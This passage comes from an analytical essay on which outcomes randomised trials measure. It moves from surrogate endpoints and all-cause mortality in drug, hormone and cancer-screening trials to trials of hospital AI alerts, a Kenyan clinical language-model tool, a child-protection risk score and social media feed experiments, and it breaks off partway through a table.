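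The four trials support two separate arguments, one against relying on surrogates and one for counting deaths from all causes. In CAST and ACCORD, the mistake was to trust irregular heartbeats or blood sugar as a surrogate. Most of the extra deaths were from heart disease, so researchers could have avoided the mistake by counting heart deaths. In the clofibrate and torcetrapib trials, most of the extra deaths had other causes, so only a count that included those causes could show the full harm.

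### The hormone trial and its global index

The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone tablets in healthy women after the menopause. Earlier studies had found 40% to 50% less heart disease among women who chose to take hormones. From 1993, the investigators randomly assigned 8,506 women to oestrogen and progestin and 8,102 to placebo. Their primary outcome was coronary heart disease, but they expected the hormones to raise the risk of some other diseases and lower the risk of others.

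They therefore defined a global index, which recorded the first of eight events to happen to each woman. A woman who had a stroke and later broke her hip counted once. They chose it because total mortality "may be too insensitive". The results come from *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002):

| Events per 10,000 women a year | Hormones | Placebo | Difference |
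|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | +7 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | +8 |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | +8 |
| Bowel cancer | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Cancer of the womb lining | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Death from any other cause | 37 | 40 | −3 |
| Global index (first event only) | 170 | 151 | +19 |

Cholesterol improved with hormones, but heart disease rose by 29%. Total deaths hardly differed, with 231 in the hormone group and 218 in the slightly smaller placebo group. Someone who looked only at deaths would have found no harm after five years.

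A safety board compared the groups every six months. By late 1999 it had noticed small increases in heart disease and clots, and had the investigators inform the participants. In May 2002 the increase in breast cancer crossed the investigators' preset limit for stopping the trial. The global index also indicated harm, and the board recommended ending the trial three years early. A shorter trial would have missed the increase in breast cancer, because the two groups had similar rates for the first four years.

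The evidence on the index is less firm than the headline result suggests. The uncorrected interval ran from 3% to 28% more events, but correcting for repeated looks at the data widened it to between 5% fewer and 39% more. The investigators relied mainly on the uncorrected figures and on the fact that rates of related diseases, such as heart attacks and strokes, had changed in the same direction.

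The index gave a hip fracture the same weight as a death, but this makes little difference to the overall result. Hormones caused about 31 extra cases of four diseases and prevented about 11 cases of bowel cancer and hip fracture combined. A prevented case would need, on average, nearly three times the weight of an extra case for the benefits to balance the harms.

The choice of events made much more difference. The index included only hip fractures, but across all the fractures counted in the trial, hormones prevented about 44 per 10,000 women a year, more than twice the index's excess of 19. An index that counted a broken wrist the same as a stroke would probably have favoured the hormones. The index also left out relief from hot flushes, a common reason for taking hormones. The investigators fixed their list of events before seeing any results, so they couldn't have chosen it to produce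 the answer they got.

### Two errors in recording the cause of death

Measuring cancer-specific mortality requires someone to decide what each person died of, and even trained reviewers disagree. In the hormone trial, local doctors and a central panel agreed on the specific cause in 82% of deaths. Random mistakes in assigning the cause mostly make a real effect look smaller, but mistakes that happen more often in one group can create a false effect or hide a real one.

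In 2002 William Black, David Haggstrom and Gilbert Welch described two such errors in screening trials. Sticky diagnosis occurs because screening finds more cases of the target cancer, and doctors are more likely to blame the cancer for a death when they know the patient had it. This makes screening look worse than it is. Slippery linkage occurs when screening or the treatment that follows it causes a death that nobody traces back to the screening. For example, a fatal heart attack after cancer surgery may be recorded as heart disease. The death is then left out of the cancer count, which makes screening look better than it is.

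Suppose screening cuts deaths from a cancer from 50 to 40. If doctors also attribute 5 unrelated deaths in the screened group to the cancer, they record 45 and the benefit looks half as large as it is. If instead the treatment causes 8 fatal heart attacks that doctors record as heart disease, the cancer count stays at 40, although screening has prevented only 2 deaths overall. Regardless of the recorded causes, total deaths fall by 10 in the first case and by 2 in the second.

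Black, Haggstrom and Welch found that cancer deaths and total deaths moved in opposite directions in five of 12 randomised screening trials. They took this as a reason to look at both counts, but it is weak evidence that either error in assigning cause of death was common. When screening changes total deaths by less than 1%, chance reverses the direction of the difference in nearly half of trials, so five disagreements in 12 is about what one would expect even if every death certificate were correct.

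### What screening trials have found

A 2015 review by Nazmus Saquib, Juliann Saquib and John Ioannidis covered screening tests for 11 diseases, including several cancers, diabetes and heart disease. *Study questions evidence that screening reduces mortality*, a summary on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that deaths from the target disease fell in 30% of the trial estimates and deaths from all causes fell in 11%. Six meta-analyses, which combine several trials, included total deaths, and none found a reduction.

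Later writers have treated this lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* describes reductions in total deaths as "very rare or non-existent". *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* states that lung, bowel and prostate screening "had no impact on all-cause mortality". The trials were too small to rule out an effect. And if no test had affected total deaths, about 2.5% of the estimates would have shown a statistically significant fall by chance, but 11% did.

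The National Lung Screening Trial is the best-known exception. Prasad wrote in 2013 that it was the only cancer screening trial to have shown a reduction in total deaths, and thought lung cancer might be a special case because it kills so many heavy smokers. The first results showed 123 fewer deaths in the group given the more detailed scan. In a longer follow-up published in 2019, 5,253 people in that group had died after about 12 years, compared with 5,366 in the other group. The difference of 113 was no longer statistically significant.

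Screening still worked. The difference in deaths between the groups was almost as large as before, but because many more people in both groups had died of other causes, typical chance variation in that difference had grown from about 60 deaths to about 100. The group with the detailed scan still had 89 fewer deaths from lung cancer.

Slippery linkage would appear as extra deaths from causes other than the target cancer. In the trials that Lei and colleagues pooled in 2025, deaths from those other causes were at most about 0.9% higher with screening, which rules out a hidden harm as large as the effects in the drug trials above.

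### The dispute over total deaths

In 2011 the *BMJ* published opposing articles on whether to judge cancer screening by total deaths. Penston, a hospital consultant, argued for this because decisions about the cause of death are often unreliable and can bias the result in either direction. Robert Steele and David Brewster argued against it. The dispute continues in more recent papers.

Supporters of measuring total mortality also appeal to what patients want. *Deceptive measures of progress* quotes the epidemiologist Richard Doll, who said that individuals are most concerned about their risk of death. Someone who avoids cancer but dies at the same age of something else has gained little. Prasad adds that doctors should have strong evidence before offering screening because it starts with healthy people. Prasad's example is a class of painkillers that suppress growths in the bowel but increase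 deaths from heart disease.

*About cancer screenings and saving lives* argues that total mortality makes useful programmes look trivial, because it averages large gains for a few people over everyone who attends. If screening gives one person in 200 an extra ten years of life, the average gain is 18 days. The paper also objects that screening for one cancer was never meant to be a cure for everything. Heijnsdijk and colleagues accept that total mortality avoids both errors in recording causes of death, but consider its low statistical power a major drawback.

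Penston is right that counting all deaths avoids bias from death certificates, but an unbiased measure is of little use when chance variation is many times larger than the effect. Doll's point is also correct, but it does not settle which measure to use. A patient who cares about the total risk of dying needs the best available estimate of how screening changes that risk. If screening prevents cancer deaths and affects no others, the fall in cancer deaths is the best estimate because it is far more precise than the measured change in all deaths.

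An average gain of 18 days is the right figure to weigh against harms that fall on everyone who is screened. People have to decide whether to attend before they know if they will be the one in 200, and all of them risk a false alarm. The average gain may still be well worth an hour's appointment.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether screening leaves other deaths unchanged. It is safer to assume that it does for lung cancer than for prostate or bowel cancer, where a small rise in other deaths could cancel the benefit. For those two cancers, researchers can look directly for the deaths that slippery linkage would hide by counting every death in the weeks after a biopsy or operation, much as the bleeding trials counted every death within 48 hours.

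Neither side defends judging screening by five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. *Deceptive Measures of “Success” in Early Cancer Detection* explains that this share can improve even when nobody lives longer. If a man who will die of cancer at 70 is diagnosed at 63 instead of 67, he counts as a five-year survivor and spends four more years as a patient.

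### What carries over to AI

These trials show that researchers can detect a harm without knowing how it arises. The explanations for torcetrapib's harm came after the deaths, and the most plausible one failed when the investigators checked it. A team testing a hospital alert or a chatbot will also list the harms it expects, and may leave out the one that occurs. Counting every death on a ward, or every emergency visit, could reveal it.

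However, deaths rose by more than 20% in each of the four drug trials, and the death rate more than doubled in CAST. Few AI systems are likely to affect deaths that strongly, so for most, total deaths can serve only as a guardrail.

AI trials can also copy the safety boards used in CAST, ACCORD and the hormone trial. The board members, who were not treating the patients, compared all the main outcomes at regular intervals and could recommend stopping the trial. A company testing a new feed on its own users could appoint a similar board and give it results on sleep and mood as well as clicks.

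In screening trials, people in the control group sometimes get the test anyway. According to Prasad, 52% of the control group in a large American trial of the prostate blood test had received it by the sixth year. In the National Lung Screening Trial, which took place before the detailed lung scans it tested were in wide use, only 4.3% of the control group had one. People in the control group of a chatbot trial can open a rival chatbot at any time, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. Researchers will get clearer answers if they test a system before it is widely available.

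Other advantages of the drug trials will be hard to reproduce. They could count deaths, a single outcome that everyone agreed was bad. The hormone trial needed an index of eight events, all of them serious illnesses, injuries or deaths, and its result still depended on which fractures the index included. Evaluating a chatbot with a portfolio of outcomes would mean comparing things that are much less alike, such as loneliness and skill at work.

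The women in the hormone trial also took essentially the same tablet throughout. The increase in breast cancer took four years to appear, and by then a developer would probably have replaced an AI model several times. A chatbot trial of that length would measure the average effect of those versions, and the version on sale at the end might have a different effect.

Finally, deaths are easy to trace. The clofibrate researchers were able to establish for 99% of participants, including dropouts, whether the person was alive a year after leaving the trial. Researchers have to ask people about loneliness or lost skills, and those a system has harmed may be the first to stop answering.

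## Randomised trials of AI alerts in hospitals and child protection

An alert can help a patient only if it changes what staff do, so its effect depends on the hospital as well as the software. In randomised trials, two AI alerts reduced deaths, and several others improved care without a detectable effect on patients. A simpler alert may have caused deaths at two hospitals. Most trials of medical AI do not measure outcomes that could show these differences.

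### Two alerts based on electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan of a model that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The researchers randomised 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 physicians. If a patient in the intervention group had a high-risk ECG, the physician received a report and a warning message. An ECG counted as high-risk if its score was higher than that of 95% of people in earlier research, and about 10% of the hospital patients exceeded this threshold.

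The primary outcome was death from any cause within 90 days. In the intervention group 3.6% of patients died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), meaning the death rate was 17% lower with the alert.

In an analysis planned in advance, most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). In the newsletter *Ground Truths*, the cardiologist Eric Topol put the gain at 7 lives per 100 of these patients. They made up about a tenth of the trial, so that gain is enough to explain the whole difference of 7 deaths per 1,000. A benefit concentrated in this group is also what we would expect if the warnings caused the improvement.

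The size of the effect is less certain. A trial needs about 12,000 people per group for 80% power to detect a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, and this one had about 8,000. A significant result from a trial with limited power tends to overestimate the effect.

Nobody knows exactly how the alert saved lives. Flagged patients in the intervention group received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died from heart disease, compared with 2.4% of flagged patients in the control group. This difference accounts for about 2 of the 7 deaths prevented per 100 flagged patients, so Lin and colleagues would have missed most of the benefit if they had counted only heart deaths.

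The intervention and control groups were in the same hospitals, so if intensive care beds were scarce, the intervention group's extra use of them could have made care worse for control patients. The comparison would then exaggerate the alert's benefit. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this problem. Some of the researchers may profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals, which is another reason for an independent team to repeat the trial.

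Several of the same researchers tested a second ECG alert, which told doctors who were not heart specialists that a patient's heart might be pumping weakly. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 13,631 hospital patients. The primary outcome, a new diagnosis of the condition within 30 days, occurred in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the control group. Doctors did not order more heart scans, but they chose better which patients to scan. Among the flagged patients they scanned, 34% had the condition, compared with 20% in the control group.

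Deaths within 30 days hardly differed, at 4.3% of patients with the alert and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). This does not contradict the earlier trial, because the second alert was much less likely to affect total deaths. It led to roughly 28 extra diagnoses in a group where about 300 people died. Even if every extra diagnosis had saved a life, deaths would have fallen by only about 9%, well within the interval. Treatment for a weak heart also takes longer than 30 days to show most of its benefit.

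The second trial is also less reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems in use and rated this trial at high risk of bias and the first ECG trial at low risk. The second trial's researchers had changed the definition of the primary outcome and the length of follow-up, and had updated the public registration after they finished collecting data.

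### Hidden harm at two hospitals

An alert with no effect on average may still harm patients in some places. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The alert used a fixed rule and no AI. It fired when creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, rose by a set amount within two days or reached 1.5 times the patient's lowest recent level. The trial is still relevant to AI because many AI alerts also interrupt staff, and an interruption can do harm even when the prediction is accurate.

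The researchers randomised 6,030 patients. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. The clinician could use it to add the condition to the patient's problem list and to open a menu of tests. In the control group, the computer logged the alert without showing it.

Clinicians noticed the alerts. They recorded the kidney injury in 70% of patients with alerts and 63% without, and ordered intravenous fluids by drip for 38% and 35%. But the primary outcome, which combined worsening kidney injury, dialysis and death within 14 days, occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% without. The relative risk was 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13). The death rate was 8.9% in both groups, but it differed sharply between types of hospital:

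| Hospitals | Died, with alerts | Died, without alerts | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | 1.00 |

If patients with alerts had died at the same rate as the control group in their type of hospital, about 27 fewer would have died at the non-teaching hospitals and about 28 more at the teaching hospitals, so the apparent harm and apparent benefit almost cancelled out.

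The benefit at the teaching hospitals could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.06. The harm at the other two is harder to attribute to chance, with an interval of 1.22 to 2.72 and a p-value of 0.003. The control group's death rate there was not unusually low either, since the same hospitals had a death rate of 8.6% two years before the trial. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the increase in risk but did not remove it (relative risk 1.58, interval 1.08 to 2.31).

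There are also good reasons for doubt. Wilson and colleagues planned to compare the six hospitals, but divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. Six hospitals form 15 possible pairs, so chance is more likely to produce one striking pair than a p-value of 0.003 suggests. The test for any difference among the six gave a borderline p-value of 0.05.

The researchers could not explain the deaths by extra fluids, medicines, visits from kidney specialists, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. They suggest that alerts may distract staff from more important care or lead them to give unnecessary treatment, and that larger teaching hospitals may have safeguards that catch the resulting mistakes. The lack of an explanation is only weak evidence against a real harm, because nobody has explained how torcetrapib killed people either. Wilson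 and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis for further research, but advise hospitals against introducing similar alerts.

The trial's safety board reviewed the data four times, but its analyses combined all six hospitals, so they could not show the deaths at two of them separately. Ethics committees had let the researchers enrol patients without asking for consent, on the assumption that an alert posed minimal risk.

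Future trials could give their boards results for each hospital, but small sites have little statistical power. The two non-teaching hospitals together had about 380 patients per group, which gives 80% power only if an alert raises the death rate from 8.6% to about 15%. A rise to 12% would probably have gone undetected. Researchers can do better by naming in advance a few features that might change an alert's effect, such as a hospital's size or night staffing, and grouping similar hospitals across several trials.

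### Alerts for sepsis and sudden decline

Trials of sepsis alerts have mostly measured how quickly patients get antibiotics. In one of two trials described by Taj and colleagues, at a Thai emergency department, 68% of sepsis patients were treated within an hour with an AI alert, compared with 60% with an older rule-based alert. The median wait was only four minutes shorter with the AI alert, at 46 minutes compared with 50.

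The other trial, in the United States, tested an alert that notified a pharmacist as well as the emergency doctors, and it also measured a broader outcome. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital during the next 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1. This count falls if a patient dies, stays longer or returns to hospital, whatever the reason, so it is harder to improve by moving a problem elsewhere. But both trials analysed only patients who had sepsis, so they could not detect harm from false alarms.

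Other systems warn that a patient on an ordinary ward is about to get much worse. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises two randomised trials with different results. In CONCERN, a system that draws on what nurses enter in patients' records reduced deaths. In CoMET, staff could see patients' predicted risk on a screen, but outcomes did not improve, perhaps because the display was passive. The CONCERN result may not carry over to other hospitals, because the trial took place largely where the developers had built the system.

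Kim and colleagues designed a trial to test a cardiac-arrest alert in four South Korean hospitals that had no part in developing it. The hospitals switched on the alert one after another, in random order, over a year that ended in March 2026. The researchers expect results in 2027. Several of them work for VUNO, which makes the alert.

The primary outcome is cardiac arrest among patients whose risk score crosses the alert threshold, and death in hospital from any cause is a secondary outcome. The death count will be important for interpreting the result because staff may respond to an alert by recommending a do-not-resuscitate order, and researchers commonly count an arrest only if staff try to restart the heart. More of these orders would then reduce recorded arrests without saving anyone. The researchers also plan to compare outcomes among patients who never cross the threshold, which could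 show whether attention to flagged patients comes at others' expense.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Most alerts predict one kind of event, but a language model can comment on any part of a consultation. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. An early study of nearly 40,000 visits reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Error rates are a surrogate for patients' health, though fewer errors should improve it.

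Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor. The primary outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

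After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another had 90 and 585. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result that depends so heavily on it is weak evidence of benefit.

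The quality of care improved by other measures. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. But there was no detectable difference in whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly. Experts also reviewed 1,000 serious warnings and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% of the 1,000 and partly followed another 57%.

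The trial could have missed a real benefit. At a failure rate of 2.0%, it would have needed about 13,000 patients per group for 80% power to detect a 23% reduction in the odds of failure, and even more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still: 14 with the tool and 17 without.

Some benefits would also appear too late to be counted. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer in Nairobi said she would have missed an infant's heart defect without AI Consult. A missed heart defect might not cause a treatment failure within two weeks, but it could be fatal years later. Measuring how often the tool makes this kind of difference would require following many more patients for longer.

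A trial can sound like a success or a disappointment depending on which outcome a report puts first. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news release from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre linked to the trial, reports the better decisions in its headline and the lack of a significant change for patients in its text.

### A risk score for child protection

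Child-protection agencies are hard to evaluate from their own records because those records consist largely of the agencies' decisions. In the United States, an agency receives reports of suspected abuse or neglect and chooses which families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a model that supports this choice in a Colorado county. The model uses a family's past records to estimate the chance that the agency will move a child into foster care within two years, and gives the child a score from 1 to 20.

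A high score could itself lead social workers to remove a child, so judging the model by how well it predicted foster care would have risked a self-fulfilling prediction. Grimon and Mills instead used statewide hospital records, which the agency does not control.

The trial included 4,681 children and ran for 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five social workers could see the scores for a random group of households, but they still made the decision themselves. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in this group. The count included injuries of every kind, because doctors often fail to recognise or record maltreatment. It was one of six outcomes that the researchers had chosen in advance:

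| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

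None of these changes is statistically significant, even without a correction for testing six outcomes. All six are in the same direction, but they are not independent, because one visit can count in several rows. An index that averages the six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but Grimon and Mills had not specified an index before the trial. When they counted each visit in any of the six categories only once, the fall was 13% (p = 0.100). The trial gives reasonable but not firm evidence that the score protected children.

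Their other checks support this reading. Neither total hospital visits nor low-priority visits changed significantly, so parents were probably not avoiding hospitals for fear of another report. A fault hid the score from the team for some children in the intervention group, and those children's outcomes were similar to the control group's. The researchers also excluded visits in the first 30 days, because an investigator who finds an untreated injury may send the child to hospital.

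The agency's own data would have given a less useful answer. New reports about the children fell by 5%, which was not statistically significant. Reports from the police fell by 12.5% and reports from schools rose, but either change could be due to chance. The number of reports also depends partly on who happens to see a child. Foster care placements were too rare to be a useful outcome measure, since the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in them.

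Investigations shifted towards children who were coming to more harm. Social workers investigated about as many families as before, and no more of those with high scores, so the score did not work as a recommendation about whom to investigate. The teams' notes suggest that it summarised a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation and recent changes at home. A test of the model's accuracy could not have revealed this benefit, because it came from how people used the model.

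Hospital records still leave out some important effects, such as the distress an investigation can cause a family in which nobody has harmed a child. Among children with low scores, social workers investigated Black children far more often than others when they could not see the score, and at similar rates when they could. If this difference is real, showing social workers the score spared some families an unnecessary investigation. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

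### Which outcomes medical AI trials report

Few trials of medical AI have been designed to test whether patients live longer. Topol reviewed all 88 randomised trials published before the Taiwanese ECG trial of 2024 and found none whose main goal was to reduce deaths. Most aimed at intermediate results, such as finding bowel polyps or abnormalities on breast scans.

Taj and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2026 and included six randomised trials of decision support for adults in general medical care. Only the 2024 ECG trial had deaths as its primary outcome. Two others measured new diagnoses of a weak heart, and two measured the time to antibiotics, one of them along with days alive and out of hospital. The sixth involved no patients. In it, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and their median reasoning scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The review does not include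 CONCERN, so it somewhat understates the randomised evidence on deaths.

Trials in heart care show a similar pattern. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found 31 randomised trials, of which 22 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Most of these outcomes measured steps in care, such as the time needed to read a scan. About two thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year, and only seven had a low risk of bias. Even the largest trial, which tested AI stethoscopes in the United Kingdom and covered 1.55 million people, had the number of new heart-failure diagnoses as its primary outcome, and this did not change significantly.

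Outcome labels can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials from several areas of medicine and classed 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. Its "clinical" outcomes include diagnostic accuracy as well as deaths and symptoms, so a trial in which software helps doctors find more polyps counts as a clinical success even if the extra polyps would never have harmed anyone.

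In each of these reviews, trials measuring deaths or other broad patient outcomes are a small minority. The reviews cover different fields and overlap, so they do not give a single figure for all medical AI.

### The case for measuring accuracy first

Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI neglects the results of treatment, and the neglect is even greater in tests without patients. They examined a published collection of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. Only 789 were nominally about treatment, and 89% of those took guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Just 16 of the 4,609 were reusable tests that judged treatment decisions by what had happened to patients.

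One reply is that accuracy studies are faster and cheaper, while trial results can be out of date by the time they appear. According to Michigan Public, the Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The last patients joined in July 2025 and the results came out in June 2026, after OpenAI had released stronger models.

Kaul and Khurshid accept that intermediate tasks such as diagnosis have been the most successful uses of medical AI, and that randomised trials have flaws, including low power, dropouts and average results that may not apply to an individual. They still want researchers to estimate how much each intermediate gain improves patients' health. They also suggest a cheaper test, in which a model has to predict the results of completed trials.

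Accuracy studies are a sensible first step but a poor basis for deciding whether to buy a system. In Kenya, better treatment plans did not produce a detectable improvement in health, even though treatment plans affect patients more directly than a system's accuracy does.

The argument from cost is also weaker for hospital alerts than for most treatments. In the kidney trial, the hospitals' record system automatically identified eligible patients, randomised them and showed or hid the alert, and the hospitals were already recording deaths. A hospital about to install an alert could do the same for little extra money, and several hospitals that agreed on a common plan could enrol enough patients to measure the effect on deaths.

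## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

People who leave Facebook for a few weeks feel slightly better, and in one experiment they also knew less about the news. Changing which posts people see has altered political opinions or hostility in some experiments and had no detectable effect in others. These studies changed the feed for scattered volunteers, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a platform changed it for everyone.

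### How a feed ranks posts

A user could see far more posts than they have time to read, so the platform's software has to choose. It typically predicts how likely the user is to click on each post, like it, comment on it or share it. It then multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. Suppose a platform gives 1 point for a like and 15 for a comment:

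| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 4% | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 |

The insult is ranked above the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. Angry comments add as much to the score as friendly ones.

George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether hostile posts affect how much people use social media, in a field experiment that reduced people's exposure to toxic posts by hiding them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as evidence that toxic posts increase engagement. A company that judged hiding the posts by engagement alone would therefore have rejected it, regardless of its other effects on users.

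Engagement is also a poor guide to what people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The algorithm showed users more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences instead made angry and hostile posts less common, but may have made posts that agreed with users' existing views more common. The audit measured reactions to individual posts, so it could not show whether seeing such posts for months changes people.

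### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay existing users to stop using a product for a time. This tests the whole product, including the time it takes up, but cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the rest. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, used this design on Facebook in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The outcomes disagreed:

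| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook |
|---|---|
| Time online | Fell |
| Offline activities, such as watching television alone and seeing family and friends | Rose |
| Subjective well-being | Rose |
| Knowledge of the news | Fell |
| Political polarisation | Fell |
| Use of Facebook after the experiment | Fell |
| How much people valued Facebook after the experiment | Fell |

The falls in knowledge and polarisation may both result from people seeing less political news, which gives them less to get angry about. Economists usually measure the benefit of a free product by how much money people would want in return for giving it up. People wanted less for giving up Facebook once they had tried living without it, so this method may overstate Facebook's value.

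Two of the same researchers later led a study about 20 times as large. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The rest, the control group, received $25 to stay away for only the first week. Both groups were therefore paid to quit for a time, which made people less likely to report feeling better just because they thought they should.

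After the election, both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the previous four weeks:

| Improvement, in standard deviations | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Index of all three | 0.060 | 0.041 |

The index improved by more than the average of its parts because averaged scores vary less. The effects are small. Averaged across the six results, the change was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to feeling happy "often". Leaving Facebook helped about a fifth as much as the average psychological treatment in a review of 419 trials.

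The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result had a p-value of 0.016 before correction, but the researchers had planned to correct for all 61 main outcomes, most of them political, and this raised it to 0.14, above their significance threshold of 0.05. A team that had measured only mood would have reported a significant effect from the same data.

The political outcomes appeared in a separate paper. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that people who deactivated reported fewer net votes for Donald Trump, but that this effect did not meet the preregistered threshold either.

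People spent most of the time they saved on other apps. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes, with no detectable fall in the total. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and provides almost no evidence about replacing it with sleep or time with friends. The 2018 experiment found a larger shift to offline activities, but it relied on people's own reports of how they spent their time.

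The effect may be larger than average for some users. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group the researchers compared by age and sex. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). On Facebook, the effects were larger in people over 35.

Seven earlier experiments found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations. The largest effect, 0.47, came from a study of only 140 people. The newer estimates are smaller and much more precise. When Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates erred in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

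### Switching the algorithm off and on

Researchers can learn more about the ranking by changing it while people keep using the platform. During the 2020 election, in the same partnership with Meta, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Stray and colleagues list three more changes that left these attitudes unaffected: showing fewer reshared posts (another experiment by Guess and colleagues), showing fewer posts from like-minded sources and removing political adverts.

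These results could mean that ranking has little influence on politics, or that the algorithm had already had its effect before the experiments began. Gauthier and colleagues could test the second explanation on X, formerly Twitter, because its users can choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for these users and off for the rest.

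The outcomes included affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects:

| Effect in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140* | −0.055 |
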